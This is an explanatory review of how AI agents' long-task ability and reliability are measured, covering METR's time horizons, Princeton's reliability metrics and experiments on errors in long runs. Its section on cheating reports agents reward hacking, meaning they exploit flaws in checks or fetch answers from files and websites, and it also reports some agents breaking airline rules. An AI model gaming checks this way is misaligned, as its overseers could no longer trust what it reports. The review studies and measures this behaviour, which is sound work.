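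If the working week is a 50% horizon, like METR's other headline figures, and the 80% horizon is still four to six times shorter, the best agents would finish tasks of about seven to ten hours 80% of the time. That would be a large advance on 2025, when the best agents managed less than an hour at that rate. But an employer who gave such an agent a day's self-contained programming each working day could still expect it to fail about once a week.

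### Tasks that call for judgement

The November update also included tasks that no program could score. In one, according to Newsroom America, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. Other coverage quotes METR as calling some of them "borderline-useful", but on either account, no model produced a clearly useful design.

The result depends on how strict the researchers were. A good evaluation is hard to design, and they might also reject a human colleague's first attempt. METR's staff know things that a model would have to be told, such as which questions their existing tests leave unanswered. Poor designs could therefore come from missing context as well as poor judgement.

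In METR's other judgement task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The task requires no knowledge of METR and is far shorter than a week of programming, so neither local knowledge nor length readily explains the shortfall. The result fits the theory that agents are weaker wherever developers cannot easily grade the work during training. But philosophers disagree about arguments, and if the correct score is the one an expert would give, people with an education similar to the expert's have an advantage because they have learned to value the same things.

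Two tasks are too few to establish how wide the gap in judgement is, and METR chose both for their relevance to automating AI research. Newsroom America quotes Sayash Kapoor, one of the computer scientists who proposed measuring reliability separately from capability, as welcoming the move towards more creative evaluations. He was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks and said much more work was needed. Repeating the same judgement tasks with each new generation of models would be the most useful follow-up, since a single result can't show whether the gap is closing.

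### Statistical objections

METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, so the step from 3 minutes to 30 is as large as the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and let the data determine the relationship. If p is the chance that an agent completes a task of length t, their simpler model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t).

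Here α is the agent's ability, β sets how steeply success falls with difficulty, and f converts human time into difficulty. METR's method makes f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a smooth curve built from several joined pieces, and required only that it never decrease. All agents share the same f because difficulty is meant to be a property of the task.

Nguyen and Fithian's fuller model uses item-response theory, which exam boards use to estimate candidates' ability and questions' difficulty together. The model allows for differences in difficulty between two one-hour tasks, for related tasks being hard or easy together, and for the tendency of repeated runs by one agent on one task to have similar results. Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly held back a fifth of the data and tested how well each method predicted it, and their models did better than METR's.

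Nguyen and Fithian found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI systems. GPT-4 was near the bottom of that range in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was above it by early 2025, so much of the apparent seventeenfold improvement between them may have been easy to achieve. The gains since then have all been above 30 minutes, where each doubling of task length requires a real increase in ability, and they have not slowed down. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and their criticism makes the recent gains more impressive than the earlier ones.

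Other objections concern the estimates of how long tasks take people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in these estimates. METR's usual method ignores people's failed attempts, although someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. Including these attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's human testers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals, by as much as people differ from one another, every horizon would be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

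METR found an error in the opposite direction. Noise in the task lengths probably inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Correcting it might lower them by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. If the two corrections could simply be multiplied, they would nearly cancel out, but only by coincidence, and each figure would still be just as uncertain.

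The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length would affect the slope. ErnestScribbler names one that the available data can't rule out: METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical professional, so the measured horizons of the newest models would be too low and the real trend would be steeper.

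At the current pace, an error in the level by a factor of 2.3 equals about 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months of progress. That is tolerable in a rough forecast of when agents will reach a given level on tasks like METR's, but deciding whether to hand over a particular job this week requires knowing the current level.

### Objections about realism

A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work at all. In one of METR's tests of this, Kwa and colleagues applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, whose problems come from real open-source projects, and again found exponential growth. The doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for models of the same period. But the time estimates for SWE-bench assume someone who already knows the project, which may understate how long its easier problems take and overstate the rate of growth.

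The researchers also rated METR's own longer tasks on 16 features that make work messy, such as whether the situation changes while the agent works, whether resources are limited and whether the problem is new. Agents did worse on the messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length. But performance improved at similar rates on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

If this pattern holds in offices, agents' performance on messy work lags their performance on clean work by a roughly constant amount of time. An agent whose horizon on messy work is a tenth of its horizon on clean work is about 3.3 doublings behind, or one year at the current pace. The evidence is limited, though, because even METR's messiest tasks had automatic scoring, and none involved an angry client or two departments with conflicting goals. Kwa and colleagues accept that progress could be meaningfully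 slower on the mix of tasks that makes up a software engineer's job.

Naam argues that agents' progress in real work is much slower than METR's trend implies. Naam compared the task lengths that agents manage inside OpenAI and Google, according to the companies' own data, with those METR's trend implies at 80% success. For matching models, the implied tasks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models in September 2026, the trend implied 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about twelve minutes.

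The 26.7 hours comes from an index of many benchmarks that analysts outside METR converted into time horizons. If METR's working week is a 50% horizon and the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter, the benchmark figure would be seven to ten hours, and the ratio would fall from 133 to between 33 and 50, which is still a very large gap.

Some of the gap could come from requests that nobody could fulfil. METR checks that its tasks have a solution, but employees ask agents for things that turn out to be impossible or are too vaguely described for anyone to do. If more than one request in five is like that, no agent can reach 80% success at any length, and its 80% horizon is zero. Naam discusses impossible tasks as one of three objections to the comparison. Such requests matter less for 50% horizons, so a comparison at 50% would help show how much of the gap comes from bad requests and how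 much from weak agents.

### Cheating, contamination and overfitting

An automatic check can pass an agent that has not done the work. Researchers call this reward hacking when the agent exploits a flaw in the check or finds the answer somewhere it wasn't supposed to look. To catch it, METR searches the records of runs for keywords and has language models read them. Several people then review the suspicious cases and correct the scores. This process is partly why one evaluation takes at least a week or two.

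After METR finds runs in which a model cheated, it still has to decide how to count them. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that preceded GPT-6 Astra, has a horizon of about 11 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on that choice. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that gap equals more than sixteen months of progress, about four times the effect of the error in human task times that ErnestScribbler considered.

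A customer who wanted a working program and got one that merely passes the tests would call the run a failure. But the agent may have been able to do the task properly, in which case counting the run as a failure understates its capability. Leaving out the suspect runs avoids judging them either way, but it assumes that the agent would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, when it may have cheated because they were too hard to do properly. Counting the suspect runs as successes gives only an upper limit. The lowest figure, which counts them as failures, is the most relevant to whether agents can work unsupervised, because an agent that cheats when it gets stuck needs someone to watch it.

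Other benchmarks are vulnerable to the same problem. In 2026, researchers at Berkeley found that an agent could score well on major agent benchmarks without solving the tasks. A high score is therefore weak evidence of ability unless the testers have also looked at what the agent did. Published scores may still be valid, since a model that could have cheated may not have done so.

Contamination can also inflate scores, even when the agent does nothing wrong. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet. If that text includes a benchmark's tasks and solutions, the model may remember an answer instead of working it out. SWE-bench Verified is vulnerable because its problems come from popular public projects such as Django, where anyone can look up the original fix. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private for this reason.

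METR found that most models' 50% horizons were similar with or without its public tasks, which is rough evidence that contamination has not driven the trend. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was 40% lower without the public tasks, which would bring twelve hours down to about seven. METR traced the difference to high scores on the public eight-hour machine-learning tasks. Those scores seemed legitimate, so the model may simply be good at that kind of work. The drop also shows how much a few tasks can affect the result when the benchmark has so few long ones.

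A developer can also overfit an agent to a benchmark by adjusting it until it does well on the available examples, so that it learns their quirks instead of a general skill. In software engineering, a score with AgentSWE fell from above 90 on visible examples to 9.9 on unseen tests. Unless the unseen tests were also much harder, nearly all of the visible score came from fitting the examples. Most drops are probably smaller, but an employer's tasks are always unseen, so the score on unseen tests is the better guide to how the agent would perform at work.

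These problems tend to make scores too high, but testing can also make agents look worse than they are. If the scaffold doesn't suit the model, or the budget for a run is too small, the agent fails for reasons that a careful user could fix. When METR moved to new testing software in January 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon on the same tasks rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Both changes were within the margin of error, though the drop in o3's scores on individual tasks was statistically significant. Mistakes in the tests also lower scores by making some tasks impossible to pass.

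### What a benchmark trend can establish

METR's trend is good evidence that each generation of agents can complete longer self-contained technical tasks than the one before. Cheating and contamination could have exaggerated some of the growth, but they can't easily explain a rise from minutes to days, especially as most of the tasks are private and people review suspicious runs. The slope has also stayed roughly similar across several statistical methods and after the addition of much longer tasks.

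The shape of the curve is harder to interpret. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI has equal units, as a thermometer does when each extra degree means the same amount of extra heat. Doubling the time horizon therefore doesn't mean doubling ability, and the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is an example. An exponential rise in task length doesn't by itself show that AI's ability is growing exponentially, and a future bend in the curve wouldn't necessarily mean that progress had slowed.

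It is also unclear how far the trend extends beyond technical work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster recent progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautions that the speed-up may not be general, because answers in those fields are easy to check and developers have deliberately trained models on them. METR found similar trends in other domains, which is evidence that progress isn't confined to programming, but domains improving at the same rate may have started at very different levels.

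A user also can't tell from a time horizon whether to trust an agent with a particular job. Like any average, the horizon doesn't show whether the agent fails at the same tasks every time or at different ones. METR runs every task six times, so its records contain some evidence about this, but it combines all the runs into a single curve to calculate the horizon.

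## Repeated-run experiments: consistency, robustness and predictable failure

Researchers have to run each task several times under the same conditions to find out whether an agent fails at the same tasks every time or at different ones.

### Counting repeated attempts

Suppose an agent has the same chance p of success on every attempt at a task, and one attempt doesn't affect the next. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is then

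pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

and the chance that all of them succeed is

pass^k = p^k.

If an agent has an 80% chance of success on each independent attempt, at least one of five attempts succeeds 99.97% of the time, but all five succeed only 33% of the time. A programmer who runs the agent five times will almost always get at least one version that passes the tests. An airline that gives the same agent five identical refund requests will treat all five customers correctly about one time in three.

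On a whole benchmark, testers work out these figures task by task and then average them, so the result depends on how the failures are spread. Here are two imaginary agents with the same average score:

| Pattern of results | Average | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task is a coin flip | 50% | 97% | 3% |
| A third always pass, a third never pass, a third are coin flips | 50% | 66% | 34% |

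METR's results for GPT-5 on tasks of about two hours, mentioned earlier, roughly fit the second pattern. If GPT-5 had had a 50% chance of solving each task, all six runs would have had the same outcome on only about 3% of tasks, but they did on about two-thirds. If its success rate averaged 50% on the tasks it sometimes solved and sometimes failed, about two-thirds of its failures were on tasks it never solved. Those failures seem to reflect missing skills more than random mistakes.

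Six successes in a row don't prove that an agent will always succeed. An agent with a 90% chance of completing a task passes all six runs 53% of the time. The "always" group may therefore include tasks on which GPT-5 would fail one time in ten, which is too often for most work that nobody checks.

### How the Princeton researchers measured reliability

To measure this kind of steadiness directly, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. One of them, GAIA, has 165 questions that people usually answer correctly but that require an agent to search the web, read files or run code. A program compares the agent's final answer with the correct one.

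The pass^k metric comes from the other benchmark, τ-bench ("tau-bench"). The agent works for an airline and handles requests to change a booking or get a refund, with a language model playing the customer. It has to follow the airline's rules, and a run succeeds only if the booking database ends up in the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton group used the remaining 26.

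The researchers ran each task five times. Where they could, they set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. Even at zero, small differences in how busy servers do the arithmetic can change the output. Many users set a higher temperature, so their agents may be less consistent than the ones tested.

The researchers used twelve metrics, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. For consistency, the main one is outcome consistency, the average over all tasks of

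(2p − 1)²,

where p is now the share of runs that succeeded on a task. A task scores 1 if every run had the same result and 0 if the runs split evenly. Two other metrics compare the actions that the agent took in different runs, first their mix and then their order. A fourth covers how much the cost, time and number of calls varied.

To measure robustness, the researchers worsened the agent's conditions in three ways and divided its success rate under each by its normal success rate. They injected faults such as timeouts into 20% of tool calls. They renamed fields and changed formats, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". They also had GPT-4o reword the instructions with the typos and abbreviations people use when typing, so that a question might end with "latest census pls".

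For predictability, each agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing. Calibration measures whether tasks rated at 80% succeed about 80% of the time. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The overall predictability score, a version of the Brier score used in weather forecasting, combines the two. It is 1 minus the average of

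(c − y)²,

where c is the stated confidence as a fraction and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

To measure safety, GPT-4o checked the run records for broken rules. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and the average severity of violations. Overall reliability is the simple average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores. The researchers left safety out because an average could hide a rare disaster.

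### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

The table gives results for seven of the models, taken from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website the group keeps up to date, and its more detailed pages, including *Benchmark: GAIA*, *Provider: Google* and *Agent: GPT-5.5*. The GPT-5.2 results are for the version without extended reasoning.

| Model | Released | GAIA accuracy | GAIA reliability | τ-bench accuracy | τ-bench reliability |
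|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 12.9% | 0.69 | 20.5% | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 52.5% | 0.78 | 71.8% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 46.7% | 0.74 | 59.0% | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 33.2% | 0.72 | 60.3% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 76.2% | 0.82 | 82.1% | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 62.8% | 0.79 | 79.5% | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 79.2% | 0.84 | 80.8% | 0.86 |

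Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on GAIA was 24 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but its reliability was only 0.04 higher. Princeton also reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. For GPT-5.5, this can be true only if the predecessor is the reasoning version of GPT-5.2, since the plain version had a lower reliability score. The group had not tested Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model, when it published these results.

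Reliability rose more on τ-bench than on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's structure may explain this. Its airline agent has a short list of tools and fixed rules, so a slightly different reading of a request often leads to the same action. On GAIA, a slightly different reading may lead the agent to a different website and change everything that follows. GPT-5.5's consistency score was 0.84 on τ-bench but 0.61 on GAIA, where two attempts at the same question ended differently roughly 25% to 30% of the time. If the explanation is right, reliability in open-ended office work should be closer to that on GAIA.

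Calibration improved most clearly. On τ-bench, the typical gap between an agent's stated confidence and its actual success rate was 67 percentage points for Claude 3 Haiku and 11 for GPT-5.5. But even when an agent's confidence matches its overall success rate, it may not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On GAIA, this ability, called discrimination, fell from 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.57 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, although the newer model was far more accurate. A supervisor who used Gemini 3.5 Flash's confidence to choose which answers to check would do little better than choosing at random.

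Agents also broke fewer rules. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one in 64% of τ-bench runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.5. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

Nearly all the models coped well with technical faults, but the test was mild. In the researchers' published outline of the code, the testing software retries a failed tool call up to three times before the agent sees an error, and each retry has a good chance of working, so the agent would see only about one call in fifty fail. Even Claude 3 Haiku got a perfect score for handling faults on both benchmarks, so the high scores hardly reflect recent progress. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) proposes a more graded test that combines repeated runs with several levels of rewording and of tool failure.

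Rewording the tasks lowered accuracy more than faults did. On GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 46.7% to about 32%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's fell from 79.2% to about 70%. Some of this drop might have occurred because the rewording changed the tasks' meaning. In one of the study's examples, a customer who "would like to depart after 11 AM" became one who wanted "nothing before 11 AM please", which turns a preference into a condition. That example comes from a different rewording setting than the main results, but GPT-4o wrote the rewordings in both.

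Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because a more capable model can solve a problem in more ways and doesn't always use the same one. Agents generally chose a similar mix of actions each time but varied the order.

### Problems with the measure

An agent that fails a task every time gets a perfect score of 1 for outcome consistency. If it improves and starts to succeed half the time, its score falls to 0, even though it is now more useful to anyone who can check the results. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash both scored 0.84 for outcome consistency, with accuracies of 12.9% and 79.2% respectively. Consistency is easier at 12.9% accuracy because nearly all the results are failures. If each model had the same chance of success on every question, two runs would disagree 22% of the time for Claude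 3 Haiku and 33% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newer model, was therefore steadier than the equal scores suggest.

Rabanser and colleagues chose this measure to separate reliability from accuracy. They reason that steady failures are easier to manage than erratic ones, as in the earlier example of two agents that both score 70%. That is true if the owner knows which tasks the steady agent can do. Someone who sees only the reliability score could still mistake an agent that consistently fails for a dependable one. Reading the score alongside accuracy removes much of this problem, and in *New Paper*, an essay on the first version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan ask developers to report both.

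Counting the tasks in each group is more informative. The τ-bench accuracies and consistency scores on the tracker fit three runs of each of the 26 tasks, although the protocol calls for five. On that basis, the scores for Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku, and the figures for Google's models imply the following numbers of tasks:

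| Model | Always passed | Mixed | Never passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1–3 | 7 | 16–18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12–15 | 10 | 1–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12–13 | 6 | 7–8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 18–19 | 5 | 2–3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 | 4 | 3 |

By this count, agents became far more dependable in the everyday sense. The number of tasks passed on every attempt rose from at most three for Claude 3 Haiku to 19 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, a pass^3 of 73%. The reliability score rose much less because the researchers designed it to exclude most of that improvement.

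The count also supports part of their argument. The number of mixed tasks, which the agent sometimes gets right, fell only from seven to four or five, and it was higher in between. At most a quarter of Claude 3 Haiku's failed runs were on mixed tasks, but the share was between 40% and 63% for the two newest models in the table. Failures became rarer, but a larger share of them occurred on mixed tasks, so a manager can't avoid them by keeping a list of jobs that the agent can't do. These are small numbers from one airline simulation, and a few different results would change the pattern.

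The comparison between accuracy and reliability also depends on their scales. Reliability started at about 0.7 for an agent that failed most of its tasks, so it had much less room to rise than accuracy. Between Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the failure rate on GAIA fell by 76%, while the gap between the reliability score and a perfect 1 fell by 48%. On τ-bench, the reductions were 76% and 53%. Reliability still improved more slowly, but the gap roughly halved in a little over two years, which is a substantial gain.

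The score also depends partly on accuracy. An agent that always says it is 90% confident would have a predictability score of 0.59 at 50% accuracy and 0.83 at 80% accuracy, even though its confidence gives no indication of which tasks it will fail. This effect makes newer models look more reliable, so it can't explain why reliability lagged behind.

Weighting the metrics equally also affects the result. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, outcome consistency on GAIA rose from 0.73 to 0.83. But the newer model varied the order of its steps more, and the combined consistency score rose only from 0.72 to 0.76. An auditor may want the same steps every time, while a customer who only wants the right answer would care about outcome consistency. Rabanser and colleagues accept that users should choose their own weights and can leave out the metrics on steps.

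A reviewer of an earlier version on PREreview, a site for open reviews of research, wanted more guidance on choosing those weights. The reviewer praised the study and accepted its main finding, but pointed out that a bank and a research assistant would care about different failures. The reviewer added that the score may count the same strength twice if agents that are good on one metric tend to be good on another. The reviewer also questioned the reliance on agents' own confidence ratings and on an AI judge of harm. The researchers use confidence ratings because most customers can't see inside a commercial model and can only ask it how confident it is.

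#### Errors in the tests

Some of the apparent unreliability came from faulty tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.8% on the original airline tasks and 71.8% on the corrected set. Its predictability also rose, from 0.56 to 0.78, because an agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

Before the final version, Princeton researchers found that agents working on GAIA could reach the correct answers through a file in their working folder, and that some had gone straight to websites where the answers were posted. The researchers blocked these routes. They also fixed a missing piece of software that had made agents fail every task with an Excel file. Both kinds of error can make an agent look consistent because they recur on every run, whether they help the agent or hurt it.

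The researchers also corrected a mistake in their own formula. In the first version, a task scored zero for outcome consistency unless every run had the same result. The range of 30% to 75% that Rabanser and colleagues gave in their essay is therefore the share of tasks on which every run had the same result. That figure is still useful, but it is lower than the corrected scores and not comparable with them.

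### Whether accuracy will make reliability irrelevant

An agent that never failed would be perfectly consistent, but Rabanser and colleagues argue that raising accuracy is enough only when agents are already close to perfect, and that they are far from perfect on the harder benchmarks testers keep introducing. In their essay, they estimate that accuracy in unsupervised, high-stakes work would have to reach between 99.9% and 99.999% before the pattern of failures stopped mattering. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level.

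They also concede that reliability, though improving more slowly than accuracy, isn't necessarily improving slowly. If the trend they found continued in a straight line, agents would reach full reliability in about three years. They don't expect that, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They can't test this with their data, since no agent in the study came near 99%. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in a thousand runs would take about 3,000 runs, even if the agent made no mistakes in any of them.

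Their results also come from short jobs, since each run had to finish within ten minutes on GAIA and five on τ-bench. An agent that handles a refund the same way every time could still lose track of a job that takes all day. The researchers used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and neither was a commercial product such as Codex.

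## Controlled experiments on what goes wrong in long runs

Other researchers have built artificial tasks to find out why longer runs fail. In these tasks, they can change one thing at a time, such as the number of steps or the mistakes already in the record.

### Carrying out a known plan

Models might fail at long tasks because they can't work out what to do, or because they make mistakes while doing it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, removed the first possibility by giving the model both the plan and the knowledge it needed. The model starts with a list of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, it gets one word and has to look up that word's number, add it to a running total and report the new total.

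Nearly all the models tested from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, which are fairly small open models, got the first turn right. Yet even the best, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. The models were close to perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them. The errors came from keeping a running total while doing both.

Accuracy also fell from turn to turn, which the simple compounding formula does not predict. Each turn was scored separately, so a model with a wrong total still got credit for adding the next number correctly. The cause may have been the growing length of the text, or the model may have been copying the pattern of its own wrong answers. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history. They first corrected every earlier answer, so any drop that remained at turn 100 had to come from length.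 They then put errors back in at chosen rates, and any further drop had to come from the errors.

Both effects appeared. Much larger models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were still nearly perfect at turn 100 with a clean history, so size largely solved the problem of length. But the more errors the history contained, the more new ones these models made. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to the fact that language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and after a page of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a likely continuation.

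All these models had to answer immediately. When Qwen3 models reasoned in writing first, their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even if every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. Even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once without it. When models could reason first, GPT-5 managed 2,176 at 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Those are 2025 models, and leading agents now usually reason before they act, so developers have dealt with much of the problem seen in the experiment.

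### Noticing a mistake and getting over it

Later work suggests that reasoning is only a partial cure. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave reasoning models 60 hard competition problems in mathematics, with and without somebody else's incorrect solution in the prompt. They told the model to check the draft before writing its own answer. Simple averages over the four competitions are as follows:

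| Model | No draft | One wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% |
| Qwen3 32B | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% |

The two strongest models lost very little, and with so few problems even that loss is uncertain. Qwen3 32B lost a lot, although wrong totals had little effect on Qwen3 models in the running-sum task. This may be because a wrong draft, unlike a wrong total, contains reasoning that a model can follow. Cheng and colleagues could compare the structure of solutions on an arithmetic puzzle, and there the models' new attempts resembled the wrong draft more than attempts made without it did. If the old reasoning is what misleads the models, it matters whether a scaffold leaves it in the agent's view or deletes it, as Sinha and colleagues' software did.

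Labelling the draft as wrong did not remove the effect. Cheng and colleagues also looked at cases in which a model had correctly judged, without being told, that the draft was wrong. Two Nemotron models recovered in those cases, but GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its normal accuracy. An agent can therefore notice an error and still be misled by it. GPT-OSS-20B also got gradually worse when it repeatedly revised its own answer, whereas taking a majority vote over independent attempts improved its performance.

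Asking models to check their work more has had mixed results. Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their total at every turn. This helped the Gemma3 models early on, but the checks filled their context windows, and accuracy then collapsed sooner than without them. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly benefited and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

A model may also miss an error because nothing prompts it to check. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) describes a bookkeeping task in which Qwen3 8B numbered each record. Partway through, Serval secretly added ten to one of the model's entries. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never returned to the correct count. When a message before each record gave the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps in every run. This was a small model answering without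 reasoning, and the task gave it no reason to check its own entry. In real work, signs of an error are often visible, but agents may not act on them, as Wang and colleagues found in failed runs of agent teams.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

People rarely write a complete specification before they ask for something. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took complete instructions from existing benchmarks and split them into fragments, which a simulated user revealed one per turn. In one example, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers "three hours" before it hears about the melting has to abandon that answer and start again. (The right answer is five.)

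Across 15 models and six kinds of task, the average score was 90% with the full instruction and 65% with the fragments. These averages imply a fall of 28%, although the paper's abstract gives the often-quoted figure of 39%. The models' best attempts got only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task grew much wider. The models tended to guess at missing details, propose a full solution too early and then stick with it.

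*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on newer models. GPT-5.6 Luna, a sibling of GPT-5.6 Sol, lost 14 points and Grok 4.5 lost 16, less than the 19 points lost by the much older GPT-4o. The experiment capped each reply at 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words), which may have left the newer models little room to reason.

To test whether the models' own early replies caused their failures, Li and colleagues replaced each of those replies with the word "Acknowledged" and asked for the final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but also 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. It raised scores by 22 points on tasks where the model had to choose software functions to call, and lowered them by 13 points on programming tasks, perhaps because later code builds on earlier code. A scaffold that deleted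 the agent's past replies would therefore improve results on some tasks and worsen them on others.

Training can remove most of the loss, at least in small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to answer a request that arrives in fragments as they would answer the same request in one piece. The models recovered 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that models have the ability but misread what the user wants. Both results fit the theory that agents are weak at whatever their training left out, and they suggest that this weakness can be fixed.

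### Crowded contexts and stale notes

In Serval's bookkeeping task, irrelevant text also harmed Qwen3 8B's ability to carry information forward far more than its ability to do the current step. Without such text, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. With an irrelevant passage before every record, it lost count in all 20 runs, although its addition within each record hardly changed. An agent that reads long error logs between steps is in a similar position, though a larger model might cope better.

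Extra text can also make a model check its work less. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that when the prompt was long, models reasoned more briefly and started fewer self-checks. Adding the sentence "Wait, let's check everything again" recovered part of the lost accuracy, and it worked better when the researchers removed the extra text.

One remedy is compaction, in which the scaffold summarises the contents of the context window when it fills up. The rationale, according to *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026), is that a model that fails with a long context may still reason reliably with a short one. Few studies have directly tested the harm a bad summary does, so the closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers tampered with an agent's notes.

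*Governance-State Corruption in Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) corrupted the stored records of six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. Scores fell by 18 to 32 points on average. Out-of-date records lowered scores the most, by 32 to 58 points, and contradictory records lowered them the least. An old record may look exactly like a current one, so it can be harder to detect than a contradiction.

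*The Delegation Danger Band* (2026) tested agents that inherit notes from the agent that gave them the job. The stronger models followed the correction when the notes contained both an old conclusion and its correction, but every model tended to follow the old conclusion when it appeared alone. The models were small, but the result suggests that compaction can fail when the summary keeps an early finding and drops the later message that overturned it.

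Errors can also build up in the work itself. For *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 models edit real documents from 52 professional fields and then reverse each edit. In one task, the model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense and then merges them back in date order. A perfect editor would end up with the original. After ten such round trips, Gemini 3.1 Pro had preserved 81% of the content by the researchers' measure, Claude Opus 4.6 73% and GPT-5.4 72%. Each edit was a fresh session and only the document carried over, so neither a long conversation nor the model's earlier replies can explain the damage.

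Gemini lost less than simple compounding would suggest. It preserved 96.8% on the first round trip, and losing the same proportion on each of ten trips would have left 72%. Python code was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models preserving it intact. This again fits the theory that agents do best on work that developers can grade automatically. Giving four of the models basic tools for reading files and running code made their results slightly worse. However, nobody checked the documents between edits, and a scaffold that compared account totals before and after each edit would catch many of these errors.

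### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) showed that a very long run can succeed. Researchers from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin tested their system, MAKER, on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In earlier tests, models working alone had collapsed beyond five or six disks. Using GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, MAKER solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves, and made every move correctly.

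MAKER used a separate model call for each move. Each call received the general strategy, the disk positions and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new positions. MAKER repeated each call until one answer had three more votes than any other, then accepted that answer. It also discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, because those were wrong more often.

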